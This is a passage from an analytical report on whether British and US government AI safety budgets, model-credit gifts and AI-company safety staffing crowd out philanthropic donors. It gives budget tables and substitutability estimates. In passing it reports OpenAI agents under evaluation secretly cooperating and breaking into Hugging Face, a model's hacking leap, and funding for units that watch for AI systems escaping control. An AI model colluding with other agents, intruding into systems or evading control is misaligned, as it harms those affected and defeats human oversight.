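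In its first months the taskforce formed partnerships with groups that early safety donors had funded, including the Center for AI Safety and ARC Evals (now METR), which tests whether AI systems could act dangerously on their own. Donors who backed those groups in 2022 can therefore claim some credit for how the government used its first £100 million. This is the steering effect described earlier, and it took little money because the taskforce needed expertise quickly and few people had any.

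### A budget set to stand still

Britain sets departmental budgets several years ahead in Spending Reviews. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the June 2025 review set aside £2 billion for the government's AI plan, including £240 million for the institute. In October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then housed the institute, published yearly figures of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, the money is for "planned activity to maintain current operations".

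The drop from £66 million to £60 million is an immediate cut of 9 percent in cash, and inflation makes the real cut bigger every year. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, £60 million in 2029/30 will buy 16 percent less than £66 million did in 2025/26. At 3 percent inflation, it will buy 19 percent less.

The rest of the science budget was growing. DSIT planned to raise funding for UK Research and Innovation, the main research funder, by 13 percent in cash terms over the same period, and for the National Measurement System by 12 percent. The AI Security Institute was one of only two lines, out of nine in DSIT's table, due to be lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The other was Britain's contribution to European Union programmes, which fell for technical reasons, such as the end of a temporary guarantee scheme. The Institute's £240 million was 0.4 percent of the £55.4 billion in the table.

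The budget may be shrinking for innocent reasons. A new body has set-up costs that don't recur, and ministers may have thought the institute was already the right size. DSIT also called the figures a guide and kept the right to move money between programmes. Still, a government planning for a fast-moving technology would not normally cut the budget of the people who test it. The first year budgeted at £60 million began in April 2026, the same month Anthropic restricted access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability.

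The standstill fits poorly with the lag model in the last section, in which outside spending moves smoothly toward a level set by AI capability. Capability rose quickly between 2023 and 2025, so under the model, spending should have risen every year. But the British government made one large commitment and projected flat spending after that. In most countries, budgets set in multi-year reviews probably stay flat until something forces a revision.

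### The October 2026 package

The revision came on 24 October 2026, when the Treasury trailed the AI measures in the coming Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists an additional £120 million for the institute, along with these sums for security:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million is for monitoring diseases and developing countermeasures.
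- £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) to defend British networks.
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

With the institute's share, that makes £415 million. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) puts the whole package at around £600 million and itemises another £206 million, including £60 million to invest in British AI companies, £60 million for research and procurement contracts, £30 million for regional mayors and £18 million for a chip design academy. These items have little to do with safety, so about a third of the funding that headlines called AI security was industrial policy.

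The total grew again on Budget day, 28 October. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the total above £700 million, including £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit that will watch for AI systems operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents.

The Treasury did not say which years the £120 million covers, so the increase in the institute's annual budget is uncertain. If the money covers the same four years as the existing plan, it raises the planned total from £240 million to £360 million, an average of £90 million a year. If it starts in April 2027 and runs to the same end date, the institute gets £100 million a year for three years.

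The period may be shorter, judging by another item in the package. The Treasury promised £10 million a year for studying AI's effect on jobs, and Reuters lists £23 million for research on AI's economic impact. If these are the same programme, that money lasts a little over two years. Spread over the same time, the institute's £120 million would add £52 million a year and bring its budget to about £112 million. Even on the slowest schedule, the new money would more than reverse the planned cut, since a budget of £90 million in 2029/30 would buy about a quarter more than the 2025/26 budget if inflation is 2 percent.

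A single year of the institute would cost £90 million, or $120 million at the exchange rate Reuters used, which is large by the standards of the field. It is about two-fifths of the $305 million in Open Philanthropy's own annual totals for AI safety.

### Credits from the AI companies

The biosecurity laboratory will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which is more than the government is putting into the whole biosecurity initiative. The credits let the laboratory use the companies' AI models without paying, up to a stated value. They cost the companies less than their face value, because the price of using a model normally includes a profit margin and a share of development costs. The laboratory doesn't exist yet, and it may not have enough work for the models to use the full £200 million.

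For these reasons the credits shouldn't be added to the cash, but they show how outside spending could grow quickly on any timeline. If AI systems end up doing much of the research, the companies that own them can give away large amounts of research labour whenever they like, while private donors would have to pay for it. A donor who had planned to buy model access for biosecurity researchers would now have one fewer good use for the money, at least in Britain.

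### Why the government changed its mind

Several events between the flat plan of October 2025 and the package of October 2026 added to the pressure to act. In the spring, Claude Mythos showed a jump in hacking ability. In July, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the agents had secretly cooperated beforehand. Members of the US Congress demanded urgent action.

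Public alarm peaked later. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in a viral post that he had resigned because AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of the leading AI companies then called for a slowdown and that attention to the risk surged. By the end of the month, some of the field's pioneers were giving the warning in the title of Olson's (2026) Axios report, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*.

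Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and a new chancellor, John Healey. This was Healey's first Budget. Burnham gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in cabinet.

If the break-in was the main cause, we would expect the money to go to containing AI agents. The £40 million security unit closely fits that purpose, and the institute's £120 million partly does. The spring's jump in hacking ability explains the £130 million for cyber defence at least as well as the break-in does. Neither event explains the largest item, biosecurity. The £206 million for industrial policy suggests that the government wants British technology for its own sake. Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, quotes the case for it: "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

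In their own explanations, ministers cite the warnings as much as the incident. Twelve days before the package, Narayan (2026) said in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that the public had in recent weeks heard "extraordinary predictions from both companies and employees" and was right to expect the government to take them seriously. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* instead reports the funding in the context of security incidents during tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which it says put pressure on governments to act.

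The change of leader is the hardest rival explanation to dismiss, but two facts weaken it. Labour was in power throughout, and Narayan, who was already AI minister when DSIT published the flat budget, defended that budget one year and a large increase the next. By then, a series of alarming events had occurred and Narayan had a new prime minister who cared about them. The events probably made an increase likely, and the new leadership probably made it larger.

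Money was also tight. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) attributes about £14 billion a year of extra debt interest to the conflict in the Middle East, and the chancellor ruled out broad tax rises. Finding £120 million for an obscure institute in such a year shows that the government had made it a higher priority. But £120 million is less than one percent of one year's extra interest, so the decision wasn't especially bold.

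The speed of this response matters for the crowding argument because step 2 assumes that governments take years to respond. The Budget came about three months after the break-in and six months after the restriction of Mythos. It must have helped that the state already had an institute, dating from 2023, to give the money to. A country without one would take longer. But if powerful AI arrives soon, it will presumably produce incidents like this one on the way, and governments that already have an institute can respond within a year. That raises outside spending on the short timeline and brings the crowding ratio closer to 1.

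Attention had not faded a month later. On 30 November the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by its two directors, and *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) covered the prime minister's call for an urgent international agreement. The budget is less certain to survive a few quiet years, since money raised after a shock tends to dwindle, as it did after COVID-19. Ministers will have an early chance to raise or cut it at the next Spending Review.

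### The institute's own grants

The institute overlaps most directly with private donors when it makes grants. It has run an £8.5 million fund for research on protecting society from AI's wider effects and a £5 million challenge fund for work on safeguards and control. Its largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers intend.

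The project opened in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million. Its co-funders are an unusual mixture:

- public bodies, including Canada's AI safety institute, UK Research and Innovation and ARIA;
- AI and cloud companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services;
- philanthropic funders, including Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures.

OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, and the total reached about £27 million ($36 million). That is close to the $40 million Open Philanthropy offered in an open call for technical safety research in early 2025.

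Substitutability between the two schemes must be near 1, because they fund similar questions and often the same universities, and a researcher who gets a grant from one needs the other less. When the Alignment Project funds a strong applicant, a private donor is left with the next person on the list, who may still be very good. The donor faces the same problem as Alice, but with a government as the rival funder.

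Yet some of the £27 million probably isn't new money. Schmidt Sciences already funded AI safety research, and Anthropic and OpenAI had their own research budgets. If a co-funder would otherwise have spent the same sum on similar grants, the project has changed only who chooses which grants to fund. Only the government's money, plus whatever the companies would have spent on something else, is additional. Adding to such a pool could still be attractive to an early donor if the gift persuaded others to match it. In the notation used earlier, r would then be above zero and s close to 1, the most favourable combination for leverage.

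### How much of the package does a donor's work

Most of the institute's other work is a poorer substitute for private giving. DSIT (2026) reported in July that the institute had more than 100 technical staff, had tested over 30 of the most advanced models, and had access agreements with the major developers. A philanthropic fund could pay for the staff but couldn't easily get the same access, because companies have reasons to open their models to a government that they don't have for a charity. It also couldn't report findings to ministers with the same authority.

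Some of the institute's work makes private donations more useful. It gives away Inspect, its software for testing AI models, which DSIT describes as an international reference point. A small nonprofit that would have spent its first grant building such software can spend the money on testing instead. The institute also uses research that donors fund, as the European Union's AI Office does with the tests that Founders Pledge supported.

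However, the Institute competes with donor-funded organisations for staff. Dividing its £66 million budget by 100 technical staff gives about £660,000 each. That figure includes computing, grants and everyone else on the payroll, and it is a little too high because the technical staff numbered more than 100. At that rate, an extra £30 million a year would pay for around 45 more technical staff. Experienced researchers are scarce, so many of those people would otherwise have worked at donor-funded organisations or AI companies. A nonprofit that loses its best tester to the government keeps its funding, but its next grant will achieve less until it finds a replacement. This crowding out through the labour market could hurt donors even where the Institute and the nonprofit work on different problems.

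The other parts of the package overlap less with what early safety donors fund. These donors wouldn't fund most work on hospital networks or power grids. The security unit overlaps more, because donors fund research on detecting AI systems that escape control, though a charity can't run a national incident response. For biosecurity, the overlap depends on the donor. Coefficient Giving funds it on a large scale, so a pathogen-monitoring grant might face considerable competition from the £165 million, whereas a grant for AI alignment would face almost none.

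The table gives rough guesses at how much of each sum spent substitutes for money from a donor interested only in AI safety. Multiplying each guess by the sum spent gives the amount of donor money that the spending replaces.

| Part of the package | £ million | Substitutability: low / central / high | Equivalent donor money, £ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 120 | 0.2 / 0.4 / 0.7 | 24 / 48 / 84 |
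| National Agentic Security Unit | 40 | 0.1 / 0.2 / 0.4 | 4 / 8 / 16 |
| Biosecurity | 165 | 0 / 0.05 / 0.2 | 0 / 8 / 33 |
| Cyber defence | 130 | 0 / 0.02 / 0.1 | 0 / 3 / 13 |
| Total | 455 | 0.06 / 0.15 / 0.32 | 28 / 67 / 146 |

On the central guess, £455 million of security spending is equivalent to £67 million ($90 million) from a donor, or about $22 million a year over four years. The dataset described in the first section lists $335 million of grants and budgets between the start of 2024 and the middle of 2026, about $134 million a year. An extra $22 million raises that by 17 percent. If h is 1, the value of the next donor dollar falls by 14 percent, or by 7 percent on the low guesses and 27 percent on the high ones.

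These percentages are uncertain because the dataset's faults could bias them in either direction, but the order of magnitude seems right. The package reduces the value of an early donor's next dollar by perhaps a seventh, even though it sounds many times larger than the field's early budgets. The institute accounts for nearly three-quarters of that reduction.

### ARIA, and the gap between announcing and spending

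ARIA is the other British source of public money for AI safety. Its Safeguarded AI programme, announced with £59 million in funding, aimed to develop AI systems that can be mathematically proved safe. Few early donors would have spent that much on one approach, although several have supported smaller, similar projects. ARIA's funding is therefore at most a moderate substitute for theirs.

ARIA's total budget is a poor guide to its spending on AI safety. DSIT planned to raise that budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, the steepest rise of any line in its table. ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026) describes work on brain implants, mitochondria, climate measurement and many other subjects. One £50 million project is a testbed for new AI hardware, intended to make large AI systems cheaper to run. Someone worried about rapid AI progress might think this project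 works against safety. Another programme, on letting AI agents deal securely with one another, is closer to safety work. If the announced figure of £59 million is accurate, Safeguarded AI accounts for less than an eighth of the £500 million or more that ARIA has committed.

ARIA reports "pivoting elements" of its Safeguarded AI programme toward the foundations and tools that future approaches will need, because AI was progressing so fast. The programme may therefore no longer be the one that was announced, and a donor who stayed out of the area in 2024 because they thought ARIA had it covered might now find a gap. ARIA also signed a collaboration agreement with the AI Security Institute in July 2025, which should stop the two from accidentally funding the same work.

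ARIA's accounts are most useful for showing how slowly public money is spent after an announcement. In 2024/25 ARIA signed agreements worth £295 million and spent £30.7 million. The next year it spent £152.3 million, still £32 million below its authorised limit. ARIA was a new organisation and says it doesn't try to spend up to the limit, so this is a slow case. The AI Security Institute already has staff and can expand faster.

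Even so, if the October increase of £120 million is spread evenly over four years from the Budget, the institute will have spent about £35 million of it by the end of 2027. On a short timeline, less than a third of the increase would therefore arrive before the critical period, compared with all of it on a medium or long one.

If the institute's budget then stays at £90 million a year, it would spend about £160 million between April 2026 and the end of 2027, and about £880 million, five and a half times as much, between April 2026 and the end of 2035. Crowding would therefore be substantial for lasting research, where total spending matters, even if the annual budget never grew further. The crowding ratio would not change for tests of next month's models.

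### Institutes in other countries

Britain has given its institute much more money than other governments have given similar bodies, most of which were created since the Bletchley Park summit. The figures below are the sums announced around each body's launch. Japan and South Korea placed their institutes inside existing agencies, which makes the institutes' costs hard to separate from the agencies' other spending.

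| Body | Funding |
|---|---|
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, from 2024 |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | S$50 million for the Digital Trust Centre (2022), which became the institute in 2024 |
| European Union AI Office | about €46.5 million at launch in 2024 |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | within the budget of the Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | within the budget of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute |

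The sums aren't fully comparable, because the AI Office enforces a law and also studies models, and Singapore's centre worked on privacy and other kinds of digital trust before it took on AI safety.

Canada's institute has a budget of roughly £5 million a year. Canada's economy is about three-fifths the size of Britain's, so spending in proportion to a £90 million British institute would take about £54 million, or ten times as much. A long timeline gives countries like Canada time to catch up, and a reversal like Britain's in several of them would crowd out donors far more than Britain's has so far.

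## The US federal testing centre

American companies built the AI systems that alarmed Britain in 2026, and the US government has far more money than the British one. Yet the federal office that tests advanced AI models has received $10 million a year for three years, and in November 2026 it was still waiting for more.

The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it more toward national security and foreign AI. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, welcomed the change. In autumn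 2026 the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. It has kept testing models through these changes. A bill in the House would rename it again.

### Appropriated and requested money

Congress can authorise a programme, giving it a legal basis and often suggesting how much to spend, but the money comes from a separate law called an appropriation. The president's yearly budget is only a request. News reports often mix up the authorised, appropriated and requested amounts, which differ widely for the centre.

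For fiscal 2026, which ended in September, Congress appropriated at least $55 million for AI work at NIST, of which "up to $10,000,000" was for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. That wording sets a maximum but no minimum. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The loan brings the 2026 budget to about $15 million, which explains why some comparisons give Britain's institute eight times the centre's money and others almost six times.

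For fiscal 2027 the president asked to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million, according to Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (2026). The House Science Committee's hearing briefing, *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), gives a new total of $27 million, probably because it leaves out $0.9 million of routine adjustments. The extra money would support 34 new posts. About $11 million of the increase was for testing American and foreign systems, and another $5 million was for researching and publishing evaluations and for promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values".

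This was one of the few increases in a presidential budget request that would have cut NIST's funding by 28 percent, not counting one-off projects that members of Congress had added. By contrast, Britain's plan of October 2025 shrank its institute while most of the science budget grew. As IFP points out, the American request predates the release of Claude Mythos, so it can't have been a response to it.

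On 13 May the House Appropriations Committee approved its own version of the spending bill by 32 votes to 28. The House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary* puts NIST's research money at $725 million, $119 million less than in 2026 and slightly less than the president wanted. NIST's comparison of the two budgets has no separate House figure for the centre. If the centre got its $28 million out of the House total, the other laboratories would get less than the president requested for them.

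The Senate had not voted on a version by mid-June. COSSA, an association of social science organisations, said that month in its *FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) that the details of a temporary funding patch were far from decided. Such patches normally hold programmes at the previous year's level. Five weeks after fiscal 2027 began on 1 October, the Associated Press still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year, so the increase apparently remains a request.

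Even a willing government would find it hard to respond quickly through the regular budget. The first one that can take account of the summer's incidents is for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. On a short timeline, that money would arrive about three months before the timeline ends. But officials have faster options. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders can redirect roughly 70 percent of the agency's main research account, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-off investments. The centre's small budget is therefore partly the executive's choice.

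### What Congress proposed in 2026

The AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. That is less than the president requested for 2027 alone. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the committee backed the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right number.

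Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives another reason. A House rule kept the bill below the appropriators' $20 million ceiling. (Transformer is a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.) A month later, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte told a hearing that the centre would need nearly $100 million a year. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Kratsios agreed the centre needed more and that the committee's senior Democrat had supported the larger amendment.

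The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July by members of both parties, would do more to regulate AI companies. Large developers would need yearly audits, and the very largest would have to hire licensed outside organisations to assess their models continuously. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists no money for the officials who would run this system.

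Even so, the FRONTIER Act might bring in more outside spending than any of the proposed budgets for the centre, because AI companies would have to pay the auditors. Some of that money would probably go to evaluators that donors now support, in which case substitutability would be high. But the bill is a long way from passing. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported a push for a committee vote in September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that, as of 17 September, none of the eleven AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor.

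The table shows how much each budget would reduce the value of a donor's next dollar, compared with the centre's current $10 million. The figures are based on an assumed substitutability of 0.3, a little below the guess for Britain's institute because even IFP's full plan for the centre includes little money for grants. They also use an h of 1 and current AI safety spending of $134 million a year, as in the British calculation.

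| Budget for the centre | Status | $ million a year | Fall in value of a donor's next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Authorisation, not passed | 20 | 2% |
| President's 2027 budget | Requested | 28 | 4% |
| IFP's cost for all the centre's assigned tasks | Think tank estimate | 84 | 14% |
| Obernolte's amendment | Authorisation, withdrawn | 100 | 17% |
| Same share of government spending as Britain | Hypothetical | 350 | 43% |

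IFP puts the last figure at $850 million, which looks too high. Britain budgeted £66 million for 2025/26, and US federal spending is about four times British public spending, so a proportionate US budget would be about $350 million.

The proposals that could realistically pass soon would barely affect donors. The larger ones would matter, so lobbying for them is a possible use of donors' money. In April, 26 organisations signed a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asking the appropriators for more money for NIST and the centre. One was FAR.AI, which early donors have supported. Suppose donors spent $1 million campaigning for a $100 million budget. The extra $90 million would replace $27 million of donor money a year. If the increase lasted only one year, the campaign would have to raise the chance of getting it by 3.7 percentage points to break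 even. If it lasted for the six years in Obernolte's bill, 0.6 points would be enough. This is another example of the steering effect, and it favours longer timelines.

### A centre that stopped publishing

The centre has become less independent, and its budget has stayed flat. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now fills in. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, two months after asking Congress for money to publish them. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected within weeks (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

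The centre had not resumed by 8 November, when the Associated Press described it as tiny, short of staff after several departures, and without a permanent leader. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), also says that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. That claim comes from two former officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding.

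The centre also has little influence on decisions. According to Transformer, it played a peripheral role when the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Its technical staff are well regarded, but no company or agency has to act on their findings. In their published documents about these models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit Britain's institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none.

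Now that publication has ended, the centre's work is a weaker substitute for tests that donors fund, even though its budget hasn't changed. A secret test can still warn officials, but outside researchers can't build on it, and the public can't use it to check what a company says about its own model. A donor who pays for independent, published tests of American models therefore has less competition from the government than in early 2026.

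Donors may eventually be able to fund the centre itself. IFP supports the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation that lets companies and philanthropists pay for fellowships and joint projects at NIST. These gifts could be useful if they brought in experts the centre couldn't otherwise hire. They would be less useful to a donor who wants public results, unless the centre resumes publishing.

### Money for AI and money for AI safety

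The government spends far more on using and advancing AI than on making it safe. In July it pledged $5 billion for AI in science, 500 times the centre's yearly appropriation. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from the National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and other agencies, which means much of it may displace other research. Total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027.

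The pledge helps to pay for the Genesis Mission, a programme that connects federal supercomputers, laboratories and data with AI systems. The mission aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. NIST has joined through its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure. A donor worried about AI deceiving its developers would have had little reason to fund this work, so its substitutability is close to zero. If the work speeds up AI development, such a donor might consider it harmful.

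The NSF funds some safety research, including the $20 million programme that Open Philanthropy helped pay for. That programme averaged $10 million a year, which is 1.5 percent of the $655 million the NSF wants for AI in fiscal 2027. *Super Intelligence*, the NSF's page on AI funding, lists the aims as new discoveries, uses for American business, a trained workforce and economic competitiveness. Counting the whole $655 million as safety spending would wrongly suggest that government funding far exceeded the early donors' years ago.

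The NSF's total budget may shrink sharply. The president asked for $4.0 billion in 2027, 55 percent less than in 2026. AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026) reports that the House committee chose $7 billion, a cut of about 20 percent. Under the president's plan, the foundation expects to fund 7 percent of competitive proposals instead of 18 percent. Many good computer scientists would then need other money, and some would presumably accept safety grants they would once have turned down. Cuts like these could therefore make a donor's dollar more valuable instead of crowding it out.

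Some general AI funding does help safety researchers. In June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for a bill that would make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource gives academics access to computing power and data. A university safety team that gets its computing this way needs a smaller grant. The overlap with the donor's budget is limited to computing, and the donor can spend the savings on salaries.

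### Why the same warning shot had a different effect

Already having an institute helped Britain respond quickly, but the United States also had one, and its appropriation stayed at $10 million while AI systems went from writing short programs to breaking into computer networks. Two incidents in 2026 that served as warnings led to an executive order, a voluntary agreement with AI companies and hearings, but no reported increase in the centre's funding.

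The American case suggests that k, which converts AI capability into outside spending in the lag model, depends heavily on politics and can stay near zero for years. Trump has taken a mostly hands-off approach to AI safety, and the centre lost a director over the quarrel with Anthropic. Funding is also hard to increase because the president and both chambers of Congress must agree, whereas a British chancellor whose party controls Parliament can announce £120 million and expect to spend it. In June, members of both parties wanted more money for the centre but couldn't get past the House's own ceiling.

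A long timeline would still make large federal funding more likely, because the politics would have more chances to change. Suppose each new administration has a one-in-three chance of funding AI safety on a British scale. Two new presidential terms will have begun by 2035 and four by 2044, so the chance that at least one administration does this is 56 percent by 2035 and 80 percent by 2044. On a short timeline, no new term begins. These odds are invented, and a later president could reverse the increase, but a government that ignores several warnings could still crowd out donors in the long run.

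### Late and all at once

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects American money to arrive in this way. He told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while, until an incident frightens or hurts people and "there might be a lot of interest in suddenly beefing up CAISI." Some evidence supports this view. Obernolte's $100 million has support in both parties, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money. It is also early to judge, because the Hugging Face break-in happened less than five months ago.

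Large sums may also go to other agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026) shows a requested increase of $215 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. That is 13 times the increase requested for the testing centre. Some safety donors fund research on export controls, but donors can't enforce the controls, so this money is more likely to make their grants useful than to replace those grants.

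Defence and intelligence spending is harder to see. The Office of Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) notes that an executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share assessments of advanced models with developers and researchers, so intelligence agencies are already involved. IFP cites a proposed defence budget of $831 billion. A thousandth of that would be $831 million a year, six times current spending on AI safety, and outsiders might never learn of the spending.

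Secret work would mostly be a poor substitute for what donors fund, for the same reason that unpublished tests are. But the sums could be large enough to matter. If a thousandth of the defence budget went to AI safety with a substitutability of 0.05, it would replace $42 million of donor money and lower the value of the next dollar by 24 percent. With a substitutability of 0.01, the fall would be 6 percent. The little public information available is a reason to be cautious about assuming such spending exists. A 2025 law gave the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons $115 million for AI, but the stated purpose was to speed up national security work, so this too was money for using AI.

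The centre would also find it hard to hire fast enough to use a sudden increase in funding. Kratsios told Congress that the government struggles to recruit testers who could earn much more in industry. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $70 million would pay for 200 people, about twice as many technical staff as Britain's institute reported after almost three years. If Congress provided that much after a shock, the centre would probably have to spend much of it on outside contractors at first. The evaluation groups that donors support today would be obvious candidates, so a grant that keeps one going could be worth more if the government's money comes late.

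## Safety spending inside AI companies

AI companies can raise their safety budgets without waiting for a legislature. They may already spend more on safety than the early donors do, but outsiders can't tell, because the largest companies don't publish how many people work on it or how much computing power those people use.

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, the Future of Life Institute asked each company how many technical staff work mainly on safety research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but gave no numbers, and Google DeepMind seems to have left the question blank. Four others didn't return the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a figure, "10+", down from 20 to 30 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The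 drop probably reflects a narrower count rather than layoffs, because the earlier answer included Z.ai's post-training team, which turns a raw model into a usable product, and the later one covered only a "Safety Center".

AI companies have become more secretive in general. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows that their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in what they disclose about computing power.

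### Counting from outside

Outsiders therefore have to guess. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) uses team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research to estimate that four AI companies employ 90 of the field's roughly 600 technical safety staff. One reader said Google DeepMind's team had more than 40 people, not 30. Another noticed that the figures for past years kept rising with each revision, and suggested that the current ones might be 50 to 100 percent too low.

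Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) reached a much larger number in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, but still called the investment in safety roles "a rounding error" next to spending on more powerful systems. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, puts the count at about 373 of more than 11,000 people at four companies, or 3.4 percent.

| Company | Technical safety staff, 2025 (*Field Growth Analysis*) | Safety staff, March 2026 (Olson, via Mentat) | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
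|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | no separate figure | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | no separate figure | 40 |
| OpenAI | 15 | about 200 | 28 |
| Meta | 5 | not counted | 9 |
| xAI | not listed | 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Total | 90 | about 373 | 123 |

The two figures for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13. A year of hiring can't explain much of that gap, so the definitions must differ. The lower count covers teams that do safety research full time. The higher count has no stated definition of a safety role, and may include people who attack models to find their weaknesses or who enforce the rules for users.

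If each person costs $600,000 a year in salary and overheads, which is a guess, company safety staff cost $54 million a year on the lower count and $224 million on the higher one. That would be between 40% and 167% of the total in the dataset of grants and government programmes used in earlier sections, which is about $134 million a year.

Spending on computing power widens the range of estimates further. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If a company spends $10 billion a year on computing, each percentage point used for safety research is worth $100 million, about the cost of 167 staff. An outsider who counted every employee correctly could still estimate a safety budget several times too high or too low.

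### What the publications show

Publications give another rough measure. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, then had an AI model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic.

Readers found two problems with using Finke's count of publications to estimate safety spending. Some of Anthropic's safety work appears only on a separate blog that Finke hadn't searched. More seriously, companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of publications is weak evidence of its share of the budget.

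Crowding depends more on the amount of safety research than on its share of the total. The Future of Life Institute counts 7 safety papers from Anthropic in 2023 and 20 in 2025, so Anthropic's safety output grew even as Finke found its share falling. All nine companies together published 22 safety papers in 2023, 40 in 2024, 41 in 2025 and 24 in the first five months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be 58, or 2.6 times the 2023 figure. The institute took over the list from another compiler in mid-2025, which may have affected the count. Even so, the increase is small for a period in which AI capability rose so fast.

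Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring mostly for work other than safety. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related work made up 31 percent of Anthropic's open roles in March 2026 and 28 percent of OpenAI's. All research, including safety research, made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

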